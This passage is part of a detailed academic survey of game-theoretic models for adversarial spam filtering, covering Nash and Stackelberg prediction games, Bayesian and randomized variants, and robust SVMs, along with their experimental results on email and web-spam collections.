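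The Nash filter had a clearer advantage when the players valued messages differently. In another test, the provider paid to store every email it did not identify as spam, in proportion to file size, while the spammer valued all spam messages equally. The Nash filter offered the best trade-off between storage and delivery of legitimate mail at almost every threshold, often by several standard errors. The flaw in the theorem does not affect these measurements, but it removes the guarantee that the solver had found the only equilibrium.

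### Four email corpora

For the 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues used four larger collections. The features record which terms occur in a message.

| Corpus | Emails | Features | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email service provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| Private mail | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
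| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

Each filter was trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. Its score was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked mail that is spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

The first comparison was partly artificial. Nobody knows whether real spammers play an equilibrium, so Brückner and colleagues computed the equilibrium changes themselves and applied them to a separate sample of 400 emails. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions.

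| Corpus | Ordinary logistic regression, unchanged mail | Nash version, unchanged mail | Ordinary logistic regression, altered mail | Nash version, altered mail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash version scored about the same whether or not the spammer altered the mail. Compared with the ordinary version, it scored 0.033 lower if the spammer did nothing and only 0.013 higher if the spammer played the equilibrium. Over many such games, its average score would be higher only if the spammer altered the mail more than about 70% of the time. On the mailing lists, about 15% would be enough. The Nash SVM lost less on the provider's mail when the spammer did nothing. It scored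 0.939 on both unaltered and altered mail, while the ordinary SVM fell from 0.955 to 0.928.

The changes looked plausible. On the provider's mail, the data generator in Nash logistic regression added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and removed 31.2. It could also alter legitimate messages, but on average it added only 0.7 words to each and removed 1.0.

### Performance on later mail

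A more realistic test used actual later mail. Brückner and colleagues trained 20 filters of each kind on early messages, divided the later messages into 20 consecutive periods per corpus, and checked in each period whether one method was significantly better than another. The table gives wins and losses out of 80 comparisons, and the rest showed no significant difference. "Deletion SVM" is the worst-case method, which assumes a spammer can remove up to 25 words.

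| Method | Against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against deletion SVM | Against Nash logistic regression | Against Nash SVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash SVM | 65–2 | 71–2 | 57–3 | 30–22 | – |
| Nash logistic regression | 57–8 | 59–5 | 57–5 | – | 22–30 |
| SVM | – | 40–2 | 30–20 | 8–57 | 2–65 |
| Deletion SVM | 20–30 | 29–19 | – | 5–57 | 3–57 |
| Logistic regression | 2–40 | – | 19–29 | 5–59 | 2–71 |

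This is the best evidence for the Nash filters, because the mail came from real senders. The Nash SVM beat an SVM with the trigonometric loss but no opponent by 74 to 2, so the new loss function does not explain the Nash filters' advantage. That advantage was largest on the provider's mail. On TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, the methods performed similarly, probably because the mail hardly changed in that time.

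The lead over worst-case methods is less certain. In the 2011 preprint, the Nash SVM beat FDROP in 24 comparisons and lost in 3, while Nash logistic regression won 22 and lost 4, but most comparisons were undecided. The senders in these collections were also not responding to the tested filters, so the results measure how well a filter works over time and only indirectly how well it withstands an opponent who is studying it.

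### When λρ is too small

To test the uniqueness bound, Brückner and colleagues started the two solvers from different random points, using 400 emails and ten repetitions. Whenever λρ was 1 or 2, both solvers reached the same equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. They still did so when λρ was 1/2 or 1/4. The bound is thus sufficient but apparently stricter than necessary on this data. With even weaker regularization, some runs did not converge or headed for different equilibria. (The text puts these violations at factors of 8 and 16, the legend of the plot at 16 and 64.)

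### The parameter that past mail does not reveal

The learner also has to choose λ and ρ. Since ρ determines how much the spam will change, a poor value prepares the learner for too large or too small a shift. To estimate both parameters, Brückner and colleagues trained on samples from the 2,000 oldest emails, tested different values on samples from the next 2,000, and compared the results with performance on all later mail.

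This worked for λ but not for ρ, which had almost no effect on the F-measure for the held-out emails, although it made a clear difference on later mail. The held-out emails were too similar to the training emails to show how spammers would adapt. Brückner and colleagues concluded that ρ is difficult to estimate without labeled mail from the future or other knowledge of the spammer. For the remaining experiments, they fixed ρ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, the values that had generally done best on the held-out mail over a wide range of λ. At ρ = 8, the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium only if λ is at least 0.125.

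### Training time and the size of the training set

Brückner and colleagues also trained filters on between 50 and 3,200 of the provider's emails. The Nash filters' advantage over ordinary filters was largest with small and medium-sized training sets and narrowed as the number of emails grew. Training a Nash filter with the line-search solver took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary filter.

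One reason is that the data generator had to choose n² numbers for n training emails, because the experiments represented each email by n coordinates. That is 160,000 numbers for 400 emails and more than 10 million for 3,200. The method would therefore require the most computation for a provider with many labeled messages, who would benefit from it least.

### Randomized players

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) extended the game to players who randomize. Spammers already insert random text, and a randomized filter gives an attacker less to learn from. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution to minimize the average value of its objective, then draws filter weights (the learner) or altered messages (the attacker) from that distribution.

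The equilibrium is again unique if the pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite, but this is harder to verify because the average costs also depend on the distributions. Rota Bulò and colleagues tested their approach on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files. They report a better trade-off between detected attacks and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in training.

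## Stackelberg games in which one side moves first, 2009 to 2011

The Nash games assume that neither player sees the other's choice. In practice, spammers can send test messages to a filter before starting a campaign, and engineers can study last month's spam before retraining the filter. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers built Stackelberg games for both situations. They used games led by the adversary to estimate how well a type of classifier would perform in the long run, and games led by the learner to find weights for a filter meant for immediate use.

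### When the adversary moves first

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) gives the example of malicious software that sends spam from other people's computers. A detector raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker can avoid the alarm by sending fewer emails, but then earns less. If the defender lowers the threshold, false alarms increase. At some point neither side gains from a further change, and the question is whether the resulting error rate is acceptable to the defender.

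In one model from this period, the adversary first chooses a transformation T and applies it to all "bad" items, such as spam. The learner sees the result and trains the best classifier of a fixed type against it. The adversary's gain W(T) is the average profit from a transformed bad item, with items blocked by the new classifier counted as zero. Larger changes reduce the profit per item. An equilibrium consists of the T that maximizes W(T) and the classifier that best counters it.

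Computing W(T) for a single transformation requires retraining the classifier, simulating many bad items and averaging the profits. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues proposed searching for the best T with simulated annealing, a random search that moves from one transformation to a nearby one. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a loss of size L with probability exp(−L/temperature). For example, it accepts a loss of 0.1 about 90% of the time at temperature 1 but only 37% of the time at temperature 0.1. The search can therefore leave a poor local optimum early on, and it accepts fewer losses as the temperature falls.

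This was too slow for most of their experiments. With one attribute, they tried a fine grid of transformations instead, and with several, they maximized the gain from each attribute separately. In one test with two attributes, this shortcut gave an equilibrium error of 12.3%, close to the exact 12.6%. In another, it gave 3.4%, while the exact figure was 5.6%.

Liu and Chawla also let the adversary move first. They first searched for equilibria with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. They later used a zero-sum game, which leads to a max-min program in which the adversary chooses the change that maximizes the learner's loss after the learner responds. This loss can be lower than the min-max loss, as in the earlier deletion game, where the learner lost 0 if the adversary moved first and 1 if the learner moved first.

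An adversary that moves first may limit its attack because the learner will respond to it. In one example from Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, 80% of mail is spam, and a suspicious word occurs in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Blocking a legitimate message is three times as bad for the learner as missing a spam message. At equilibrium, the spammer removes the word from only 59% of the spam that contains it, and 67.5% of all spam gets through. If the spammer removed the word more often, the learner would do best to block all mail, because too much of the mail without the word would be spam. Against a filter that never changed, the spammer would gain most by removing the word every time. The restraint makes sense only because the model treats all spammers as one player, since a single spammer among thousands has little effect on the filter and no reason to hold back.

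### Choosing attributes for the long run

These equilibria were used mainly to decide which attributes a classifier should measure. In the next example, each attribute follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the classes are the same size. The adversary earns 1 for each undetected bad item, minus a penalty for each unit by which the attribute changes.

| Attribute | Mean, good items | Mean, bad items | Penalty per unit | Error before any change | Error at equilibrium |
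| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

The third attribute separates the classes best at first, but the adversary can change it without penalty. The penalty for changing the first attribute is so high that the error stays the same, but that attribute was never very informative. The second is the best choice in the long run, although it has neither the lowest initial error nor the highest penalty.

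The differences were larger in a simulation with five attributes, in which 30% of the items were bad. A classifier that used attributes 4 and 5 had an error of 2.3% before any changes and 29.7% afterwards, about the same as accepting every item. With attributes 1 and 2, the error rose only from 7.7% to 12.5%.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the method to 5,850 applications from an online lending company, where applicants may lie. A naive Bayes classifier identified good and bad loans with about 90% accuracy before any simulated lying. If applicants could change everything for free, accuracy fell to about 61%. If they faced a $500 penalty for improving any of five credit-related attributes by one level, accuracy was 72%, and penalties of $300 to $600 gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the lender need not prepare for the worst case, and that doing so could force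 it to raise interest rates for everyone and lose good borrowers.

However, the 90% figure is partly an artifact. To get enough bad loans, the researchers took applications the company had removed, cut the stated incomes to a third, tripled the debt ratios and lowered the credit scores. Some of those applicants might have repaid. The researchers also simulated the lies, so the study illustrates how a lender could use the model but does not test its predictions.

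### The dispute over who should lead

Brückner and Scheffer objected that an adversary who moves first reveals its changes, which leaves the learner with an ordinary training problem on the changed data. That problem is easier than the one real spam filters have to solve.

In the account of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, the learner chooses the attributes and the type of classifier before the game begins, and the game covers only the later cycle in which the adversary adapts and the learner retrains. They see this earlier choice as the learner's advantage because it sets the terms of the game. Kantarcıoğlu and Xi add in a later survey, *Adversarial Data Mining*, that a learner who finds the equilibrium unsatisfactory can raise the penalties, measure other attributes or switch to another algorithm. For instance, a lender could start verifying home ownership and run the model again with a higher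 penalty for lying about it.

The adversary-led game is therefore more useful for deciding what to build than for setting a filter's weights. Its equilibrium classifier is the best response to spam that spammers may not yet be sending, and the model gives no guarantee until they do. The model also requires an estimate of what the bad items looked like before anyone disguised them, and Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest using spam from the mid-1990s.

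### When the learner moves first

In the 2011 game of Brückner and Scheffer, the learner commits to weights w, and the data generator sees them before altering the messages. The cost functions are those of the Nash game. The learner solves

minimize Σᵢ aᵢ L(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject to the altered messages zᵢ minimizing

Σᵢ gᵢ ℓ(w·zᵢ) + (ρ/2n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where L is the learner's loss and ℓ the data generator's. If the data generator has several equally good responses, the learner assumes the one that is worst for itself.

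This is a bilevel problem, and such problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear. The main difficulty comes from limits on which messages the data generator may send. Under these limits, the generator's best response may not vary smoothly with w, so the learner cannot rely on the gradient of its objective. Existing general methods worked only on small problems and did not always reach even a local optimum.

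Brückner and Scheffer avoided this by assuming that every point in the feature space corresponds to some message. If ℓ is also convex and smooth, the best response is the point where the slope of the data generator's cost is zero. Moving a message at right angles to w adds to the transformation cost without changing the score, so the data generator moves it only along w:

zᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n gᵢ/ρ) ℓ′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²).

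Here ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ. For the email provider's mail, which has more than 540,000 features, this replaces all the changes to each message with one unknown number, τᵢ. The learner can then minimize its objective over w and the τᵢ together, subject to one equation per message.

The resulting problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer solve it with sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a quadratic approximation. The method finds a local optimum efficiently but may miss a better solution elsewhere.

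### What the learner gains by leading

When the learner moves first, the data generator sees the learner's weights before responding, so the learner does not need a unique equilibrium or an opponent who aims for the same one. If the data generator has a unique best response to every choice of weights w, the learner's loss is also never higher than at a Nash equilibrium, because the learner could commit to its equilibrium weights and the data generator would respond exactly as it does there.

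The earlier example with one spam message had three Nash equilibria. In the best of them, the learner used a weight of 1.97 and the spammer reduced the feature from 4.4 to 2.45. A learner that moves first would choose a weight of about 1.54, and the spammer would then reduce the feature only to 2.88. Both players' costs fall, the learner's from 0.027 to 0.024 and the spammer's from 6.7 to 5.6. The learner chooses a smaller weight when it moves first because it takes into account that a larger one makes the spammer reduce the feature more. In the simultaneous game, it treats the altered message as fixed and raises its weight to detect it.

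### Linear loss and uneven margins

The simplest version gives the data generator a linear loss, ℓ(s) = s, so that every sender wants as low a score as possible. The slope is then always 1. With equal weights for all messages, τᵢ = −1/ρ, and every score falls by

κ = ‖w‖²/ρ.

If the squared length of w is 4 and ρ is 8, every score falls by 0.5. A spam message then needs a margin of 1.5 before the change to have a margin of 1 after it. A legitimate message needs only 0.5, because a lower score moves it further to the correct side. With the hinge loss, the game is equivalent to the existing SVM with uneven margins. As ρ grows, κ goes to zero and the game reduces to the ordinary SVM.

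As in the Nash games, the data generator can change fractions of a word. Suppose the filter's vocabulary has two incriminating words with weight 1 and two innocent words with weight −1. The data generator then removes an eighth of each incriminating word and adds an eighth of each innocent one. Each of the four changes lowers the score by 0.125, for a total of 0.5.

The linear version also depends on the filter having no separate constant b. If the learner could choose b without a penalty, it could cancel the uniform fall in scores by adding κ to b. Training would then give the same w as an ordinary SVM, and the game would only make the threshold for blocking mail stricter.

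With the logistic loss, ℓ(s) = log(1 + exp(s)), the change depends on the score. For the same values of ‖w‖² and ρ, the data generator lowers the score of a spam message from 2 to about 1.59, but lowers the score of a legitimate message only from −2 to −2.06. A legitimate message with a low score already gets through, so its sender has little to gain from altering it.

### Results on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer tested three versions of the game on the four email collections they also used for the Nash filters. The learner used the logistic loss in all three. They trained each filter on 400 early messages and compared the methods in 20 later periods per collection. The table shows significant wins and losses out of 80 comparisons. The "rescaling SVM" is the worst-case method of Teo and colleagues, in which the adversary multiplies word counts.

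| Version of the game | Against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against rescaling SVM | Against Nash logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Linear loss | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Worst case | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 | 2–57 |

The logistic version did best of the three but was not meaningfully better than Nash logistic regression, and most of those 80 comparisons showed no significant difference. Letting the learner lead instead of having both players move at once made little difference on this mail. As in the Nash tests, the senders were not responding to the filters, so the tests did not measure whether leading helps against senders who do respond.

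The 69 wins against the SVM probably overstate the Stackelberg filters' advantage. The SVM lost to logistic regression by 44 to 6 in this study but beat it by 40 to 2 in the 2012 study of the same collections, possibly because the two studies chose the settings differently. Logistic regression is the fairer comparison because it uses the same loss as the Stackelberg filters and differs only in not modeling an opponent.

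The linear version was the fastest of the game models to train. As with the Nash filters, the accuracy advantage over ordinary methods shrank as the training set grew, while the difference in training time increased.

Brückner and Scheffer also counted how many words the data generator added to and deleted from an average message in the logistic version.

| ρ | Added to spam | Deleted from spam | Added to legitimate mail | Deleted from legitimate mail |
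| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Legitimate mail stays almost unchanged, as in the Nash game, although nothing in the transformation cost protects it. Changes to spam become rarer as ρ increases, but slowly at first, with an increase from 4 to 64 only halving them. This is probably because the learner can use larger weights when the transformation cost is high, and larger weights give the spammer more to gain from each change.

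### How much the worst-case assumption costs

In the worst-case version, the data generator tries to maximize the learner's loss, so it makes legitimate mail look like spam as well as making spam look legitimate. In the linear example, each message moves a distance of ‖w‖/ρ = 0.25. An adversary that could move every message that far in the most harmful direction would lower all margins by 0.5. Legitimate mail would then also need a margin of 1.5, three times what the linear game requires. Guarding against changes to legitimate mail that no sender wants to make would leave the filter somewhat worse at detecting spam.

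This may well be why the worst-case version lost to the Nash filter by 57 to 2, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption. The rescaling SVM also assumes the worst about legitimate mail, and it beat the worst-case Stackelberg version by 39 to 10. Its adversary can only multiply the counts of words that a message already contains, whereas the Stackelberg adversary can move a message in any direction. Which changes the adversary can make seems to matter at least as much as its motive. The two methods also use different losses for the learner, which could explain part of the gap.

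The results suggest that worst-case training can still be useful when the opponent is not purely hostile. The worst-case version never did significantly worse than logistic regression and did better in 29 of the 80 comparisons. If the learner knows nothing about the senders' aims, a pessimistic model may therefore be better than one with no opponent. Even a rough idea of those aims helped more, since the linear version, which assumed that all senders want low scores, beat the worst-case version by 46 to 17.

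### Exact solutions for the least-squares game

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 that an algorithm can find the global optimum of one version of the learner-led game in polynomial time. In this version, both players use the squared loss. The learner wants to predict the true value y, and the data provider wants the prediction to be z. For instance, an insurance customer may misreport personal data to get a lower premium. The newer field of strategic classification also studies this kind of situation.

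The provider minimizes (w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖² over the altered data x̂. Its best response is again a shift along w, and the learner's prediction becomes

(w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

This is a weighted average of the honest prediction and the provider's target. For example, if the honest prediction for a wine is 5, its producer wants an 8, and α is 0.5, the prediction is (5 + 4)/1.5 = 6. Large model weights bring the prediction closer to the provider's target, so the learner has a reason to keep them small even without a regularizer.

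The learner has to minimize the squared difference between this fraction and y, which is not a convex problem. Bishop and colleagues searched for the lowest possible loss by bisection, solving a semidefinite program at each step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, replaced about 30 such programs with one by treating the lowest loss as an unknown. They then simplified it to a second-order cone program. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took more than two hours, the single semidefinite program took three minutes, and the cone program took 0.37 seconds. The paper's main figure, a speed-up of more than 20,000 times, excludes a matrix decomposition that took another 0.41 seconds. With that step included, the speed-up is almost 10,000 times.

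That decomposition becomes slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, removed it with a change of variables:

v = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and u = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The prediction then becomes [(1 + u)z + √γ v·x]/2, which is linear in u and v. The new variables also satisfy ‖v‖² + u² = 1, because 4α + (α − 1)² = (α + 1)². The game is therefore an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. Algorithms for this problem need only multiply the data matrix by vectors, so they can skip its zeros. With 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and 0.1% of the entries nonzero, the fastest algorithm took 0.24 seconds, compared with 18 minutes for the cone program.

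Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve the same problem by alternately solving a system of linear equations and rescaling the result to length 1. The system's matrix never changes, so the program has to factor it only once.

These solvers remove the risk of stopping at a poor local optimum. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested the exact methods on wine ratings with simulated providers and found lower average error than with ridge regression or the nonlinear program of Brückner and Scheffer. But the solvers' speed depends on using the squared loss and assuming that providers can move their data anywhere in the feature space. The learner must also know every provider's target z. The squared loss is better suited to predicting prices and ratings than to filtering spam, since it penalizes a filter for giving a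 spam message too high a score.

The problem is harder when the adversary has several best responses. Suppose a spammer loses exactly as much by disguising a message as he gains from its delivery. He is then indifferent between disguising the message and sending it unchanged, but his choice still affects the learner. An optimistic learner assumes that he will send it unchanged, and a pessimistic one prepares for the disguise. Brückner and Scheffer took the pessimistic view in their general definition, but their assumptions gave every message a single best response in feature space, which made the two views equivalent. Since 2024, Benfield and colleagues have worked on pessimistic bilevel methods that do not require a unique response.

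## What the models assumed about the adversary, and how the assumptions fared

Most of the games assume that the learner knows what the adversary wants and what each change costs it. They also assume that the adversary knows the filter, or at least the learner's aims. Researchers began to relax and test these assumptions around 2012.

| Model | What the adversary wants | What a change costs | What the adversary knows | Who moves first |
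| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Profit from delivered spam | A price per changed feature | The ordinary filter | Learner, who later replies once |
| Lowd and Meek | The least altered message that gets through | A weighted sum of changes | Only the filter's decisions on test messages | Learner, who never replies |
| Globerson and Roweis | The largest loss for the learner | Nothing up to K deletions, and more are impossible | The weights | Learner |
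| Xu and colleagues | The largest loss for the learner | Nothing within a budget shared by all examples | The weights | Learner |
| Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues | Profit from undetected items | A lower profit per item | How the learner will retrain | Adversary |
| Brückner and Scheffer (2011) | Low scores for all messages | Squared distance | The weights | Learner |
| Brückner and colleagues | Low scores for all messages | Squared distance | Both cost functions, but not the weights | Neither |

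A learner that assumes a worst-case adversary doesn't need to know the adversary's motives. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) calls such models overly conservative, especially with the hinge loss, because the modeled adversary keeps disguising spam that already gets through the filter. The other game models avoid this problem but require more knowledge of the adversary than a learner usually has.

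### Opponents with unknown goals

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) models a learner that is unsure of the adversary's goal but has a prior probability distribution over the goal's parameters. At a Bayesian equilibrium, each possible adversary, or "type", makes its own best choice and the learner minimizes its average loss over all types, so none of them gains by deviating alone.

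With the squared loss, it is easy to see how uncertainty changes the learner's choice. Let x̂ be the altered input, which depends on the adversary's type. For given choices by the types, the learner's average loss on an example is

(w·(average of x̂) − y)² + variance of w·x̂.

A learner that planned for the average adversary would minimize only the first term. The second term is a regularizer that discourages large weights on features whose alteration is hard to predict. Suppose there is one feature and the correct output is 4. If the adversary is certain to set the feature to 2, the best weight is 2. If the values 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average loss is (2w − 4)² + w², and the best weight falls to 1.6.

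Großhans and colleagues derived conditions under which there is exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and compared its predictions with those of the Nash, min-max and ordinary regression models. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same type of game. A variational inequality is a condition of the form g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0 for every allowed v, like the one used in Rosen's uniqueness argument.

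Adversarial risk analysis drops the search for an equilibrium. It advises only the learner, who treats the opponent's decision as a random event and estimates its probability. Naveiro and colleagues applied this approach to the 2004 spam game. Their learner assigns distributions to the spammer's gains, costs and expected chance of detection. It then draws 1,000 sets of values and computes the spammer's best disguise for each. Let q(x, x′) be the share of draws in which the spammer turns message x into x′. The filter estimates the probability that a spam message arrives as x′ by

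Σ q(x, x′) P(x | spam),

where the sum runs over all possible originals x. The 2004 filter uses the same sum, but with every q equal to 0 or 1.

In the earlier example, the 2004 filter assumed that the spammer would always use a disguise, so it let an undisguised email through despite odds of about 25 to 1 that it was spam. If the filter instead assumes a 30% chance that the spammer will skip the disguise, it multiplies those odds by 0.3. The result is about 7 to 1, above the threshold of 5.5 to 1, so the filter blocks the email.

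The expected chance of detection is the hardest of these quantities to specify. It depends on what the spammer believes about the filter, which depends on what the spammer thinks the learner believes about spammers, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop this regress by centering the distribution on the learner's own probability that the message is spam.

Naveiro and colleagues tested their filter, which used probability distributions for the spammer's gains and costs, on SpamBase with a spammer who could add one word to each message. It classified 91.9% of the emails correctly, compared with 76.1% for ordinary naive Bayes. But the spammer's true gains and costs were the averages of the learner's distributions, so the learner's assumptions about the spammer were nearly correct. In a further test, the spammer's beliefs about the chance of detection differed from what the learner expected.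 The new filter's accuracy stayed above 87%, and it did better than a game-theoretic filter that assumed a single value for those beliefs. When the spammer behaved as expected, the two filters performed similarly, and a learner that overestimated its uncertainty lost accuracy. This test did not vary the spammer's gains and costs.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the filter must run a simulation for every possible original of every email it receives. Sampling half of the originals halved the median time and reduced accuracy to 90.5%, while sampling a tenth reduced accuracy to 84.1%. On emails from the energy company Enron, with up to two added words, the sampled version was 82.4% accurate, compared with 53.4% for naive Bayes. But it blocked 13% of legitimate mail, which is far too much for practical use.

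A prior over the transformation cost does not supply the missing information either. Brückner and colleagues could not estimate the cost from past mail, and the same mail gives a learner little basis for choosing the prior.

### Hiding the filter

Assuming that the adversary knows the weights is less pessimistic than it seems. Email providers do not publish their filters, but an attacker who sees enough of a filter's decisions can often train a close copy. Vorobeychik and Li asked whether a learner can prevent this by switching at random between two classifiers.

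Suppose the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the learner uses the first with probability p. The attacker's best copy is whichever classifier the learner uses more often, and its error is Δ·min(p, 1 − p). If the classifiers disagree on 10% of inputs and the learner uses each half the time, the copy's error is 5%.

Randomizing also makes the filter less accurate if one classifier is worse than the other. Let e be the difference between their error rates, and let the learner give weight β to the attacker's error and 1 − β to its own. The learner should toss a fair coin if βΔ > (1 − β)e, and always use the more accurate classifier if the inequality is reversed. Unequal probabilities are never better than both of these options. With Δ = 10% and e = 2%, the coin toss is best whenever β is above 1/6.

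In tests on Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained the two classifiers on separate sets of features. Randomizing made the filter harder to copy, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew, probably because the classifiers became more alike. A provider with plenty of data may therefore be only slightly pessimistic in assuming that the adversary knows the filter.

### Distance and effort

Most of the games penalize the adversary for the distance between the original and altered features. This can be a poor measure of a spammer's effort, since replacing "money" with "cash" changes two features but leaves the offer intact. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) therefore groups interchangeable features, such as synonyms or spelling variants, into equivalence classes and penalizes swaps within a class less. Dalvi and colleagues had also allowed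 synonym swaps, but penalized them as much as inserting a word.

In simulations on Enron emails, disguising spam had a much lower cost under the new cost function, especially when the classes were large. A learner that measures cost by distance would therefore underestimate how many spammers can disguise their emails.

Feature selection, the common practice of dropping features that add little accuracy, can make a filter easier to evade. If a filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores. Li and Vorobeychik tested this with four kinds of classifier, using between 5 and 1,000 features. Without an attack, the error stopped falling at a certain number of features. The best number was higher under attack, even though using more features increases the risk of overfitting. Dekel and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for deleted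 features.

One remedy is to replace each equivalence class with a single feature that records whether any of its members occurs. In simulated attacks, this often beat Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters on the Enron emails, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

The other remedy is a new Stackelberg game in which every spam message has its own adversary with a limited budget. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost disguise and sends the original message if that disguise would exceed its budget. Words are either present or absent, so this game avoids the fractional words of the earlier prediction games. The learner solves an integer program, which would be far too large if it listed every adversary and every disguise. Li and Vorobeychik therefore group the spam into 100 clusters and add disguises to the program only as the simulated adversaries find them.

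This method had the lowest error on all three data sets in the study, but the test attacker followed the same model the method was trained against. The Stackelberg filters were designed for a different cost function, which probably explains part of their higher error. The integer program also handles only dozens of features, according to the 2018 paper, whereas real spam filters use thousands.

### How strong an attack to expect

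Even with a suitable measure of cost, the learner has to assume how much the adversary will change its examples. *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) compared two such assumptions. Under both, the adversary changes only malicious examples and maximizes the learner's hinge loss, and duality turns the min-max problem into a single convex minimization, as in FDROP.

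In the free-range model, the adversary can move each feature up to a fraction c of the way to the lowest or highest value it normally takes. At c = 0.5, a feature that ranges from 0 to 10 and has the value 4 can move to any value between 2 and 7.

In the restrained model, the adversary moves each feature only toward a target, such as the average of legitimate examples. If the feature has the value x and the target is t, it can cover at most a share

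s(1 − r|t − x|/(|x| + |t|))

of the distance between them. The constants s and r lie between 0 and 1, and a larger s or a smaller r means a stronger attack. With s = 1 and r = 0.5, a feature can move three quarters of the way from 6 to 2, but only half of the way from 6 to 0. The formula reflects the idea that a large change makes a message less useful to the spammer.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately tested the classifiers with a different attack, which moved each malicious example a fixed share of the way toward a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table gives the accuracy on SpamBase, with s = 1 for the restrained versions.

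| Attack assumed in training | No attack | Moved 30% | Moved 50% | Moved 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary SVM) | 88.1% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| Free-range, c = 0.1 | 88.2% | 85.2% | 81.7% | 75.7% |
| Free-range, c = 0.5 | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Free-range, c = 0.9 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Restrained, r = 0.9 | 87.4% | 82.1% | 76.6% | 72.0% |
| Restrained, r = 0.5 | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
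| Restrained, r = 0.1 | 83.6% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 81.5% |

On these emails, preparing for a moderate attack of either kind helped a great deal and reduced accuracy on unaltered mail by only about one percentage point. The choice of model mattered more on a collection of 350,000 web pages, some of them spam. Without an attack, the ordinary SVM was about 87% accurate, but the free-range version with c = 0.5 was only 68.4% accurate. With c = 0.7, its accuracy was 60.6% whatever the strength of the attack, which suggests it put every page in the same class.

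The restrained version did better. With s = 0.5 and r = 1, its accuracy was 85.5% without an attack. When the malicious pages moved halfway, its accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 65.9% for the ordinary SVM. The restrained model's accuracy on unaltered pages fell as the assumed attack grew stronger, to 82.2% at s = 0.9, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that it loses nothing when there is no attack is slightly too favorable.

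### Attacks aimed at the classifier under test

These results are more convincing because the actual attacks differed from the assumed ones, but the test attack did not depend on the classifier. The earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4) gives the point (1, 1) a score of 7. Moving the point a distance of 1 toward a legitimate example at (−1, 1) lowers the score to 4, while moving it the same distance directly against the weights lowers the score to 2. A test that uses only the first kind of move overstates the classifier's robustness.

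In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tested classifiers with attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. This direction is the same everywhere for a linear classifier, and the dual norm already gives the worst-case result. It varies from point to point for a neural network or an SVM with a nonlinear kernel, so the attack takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

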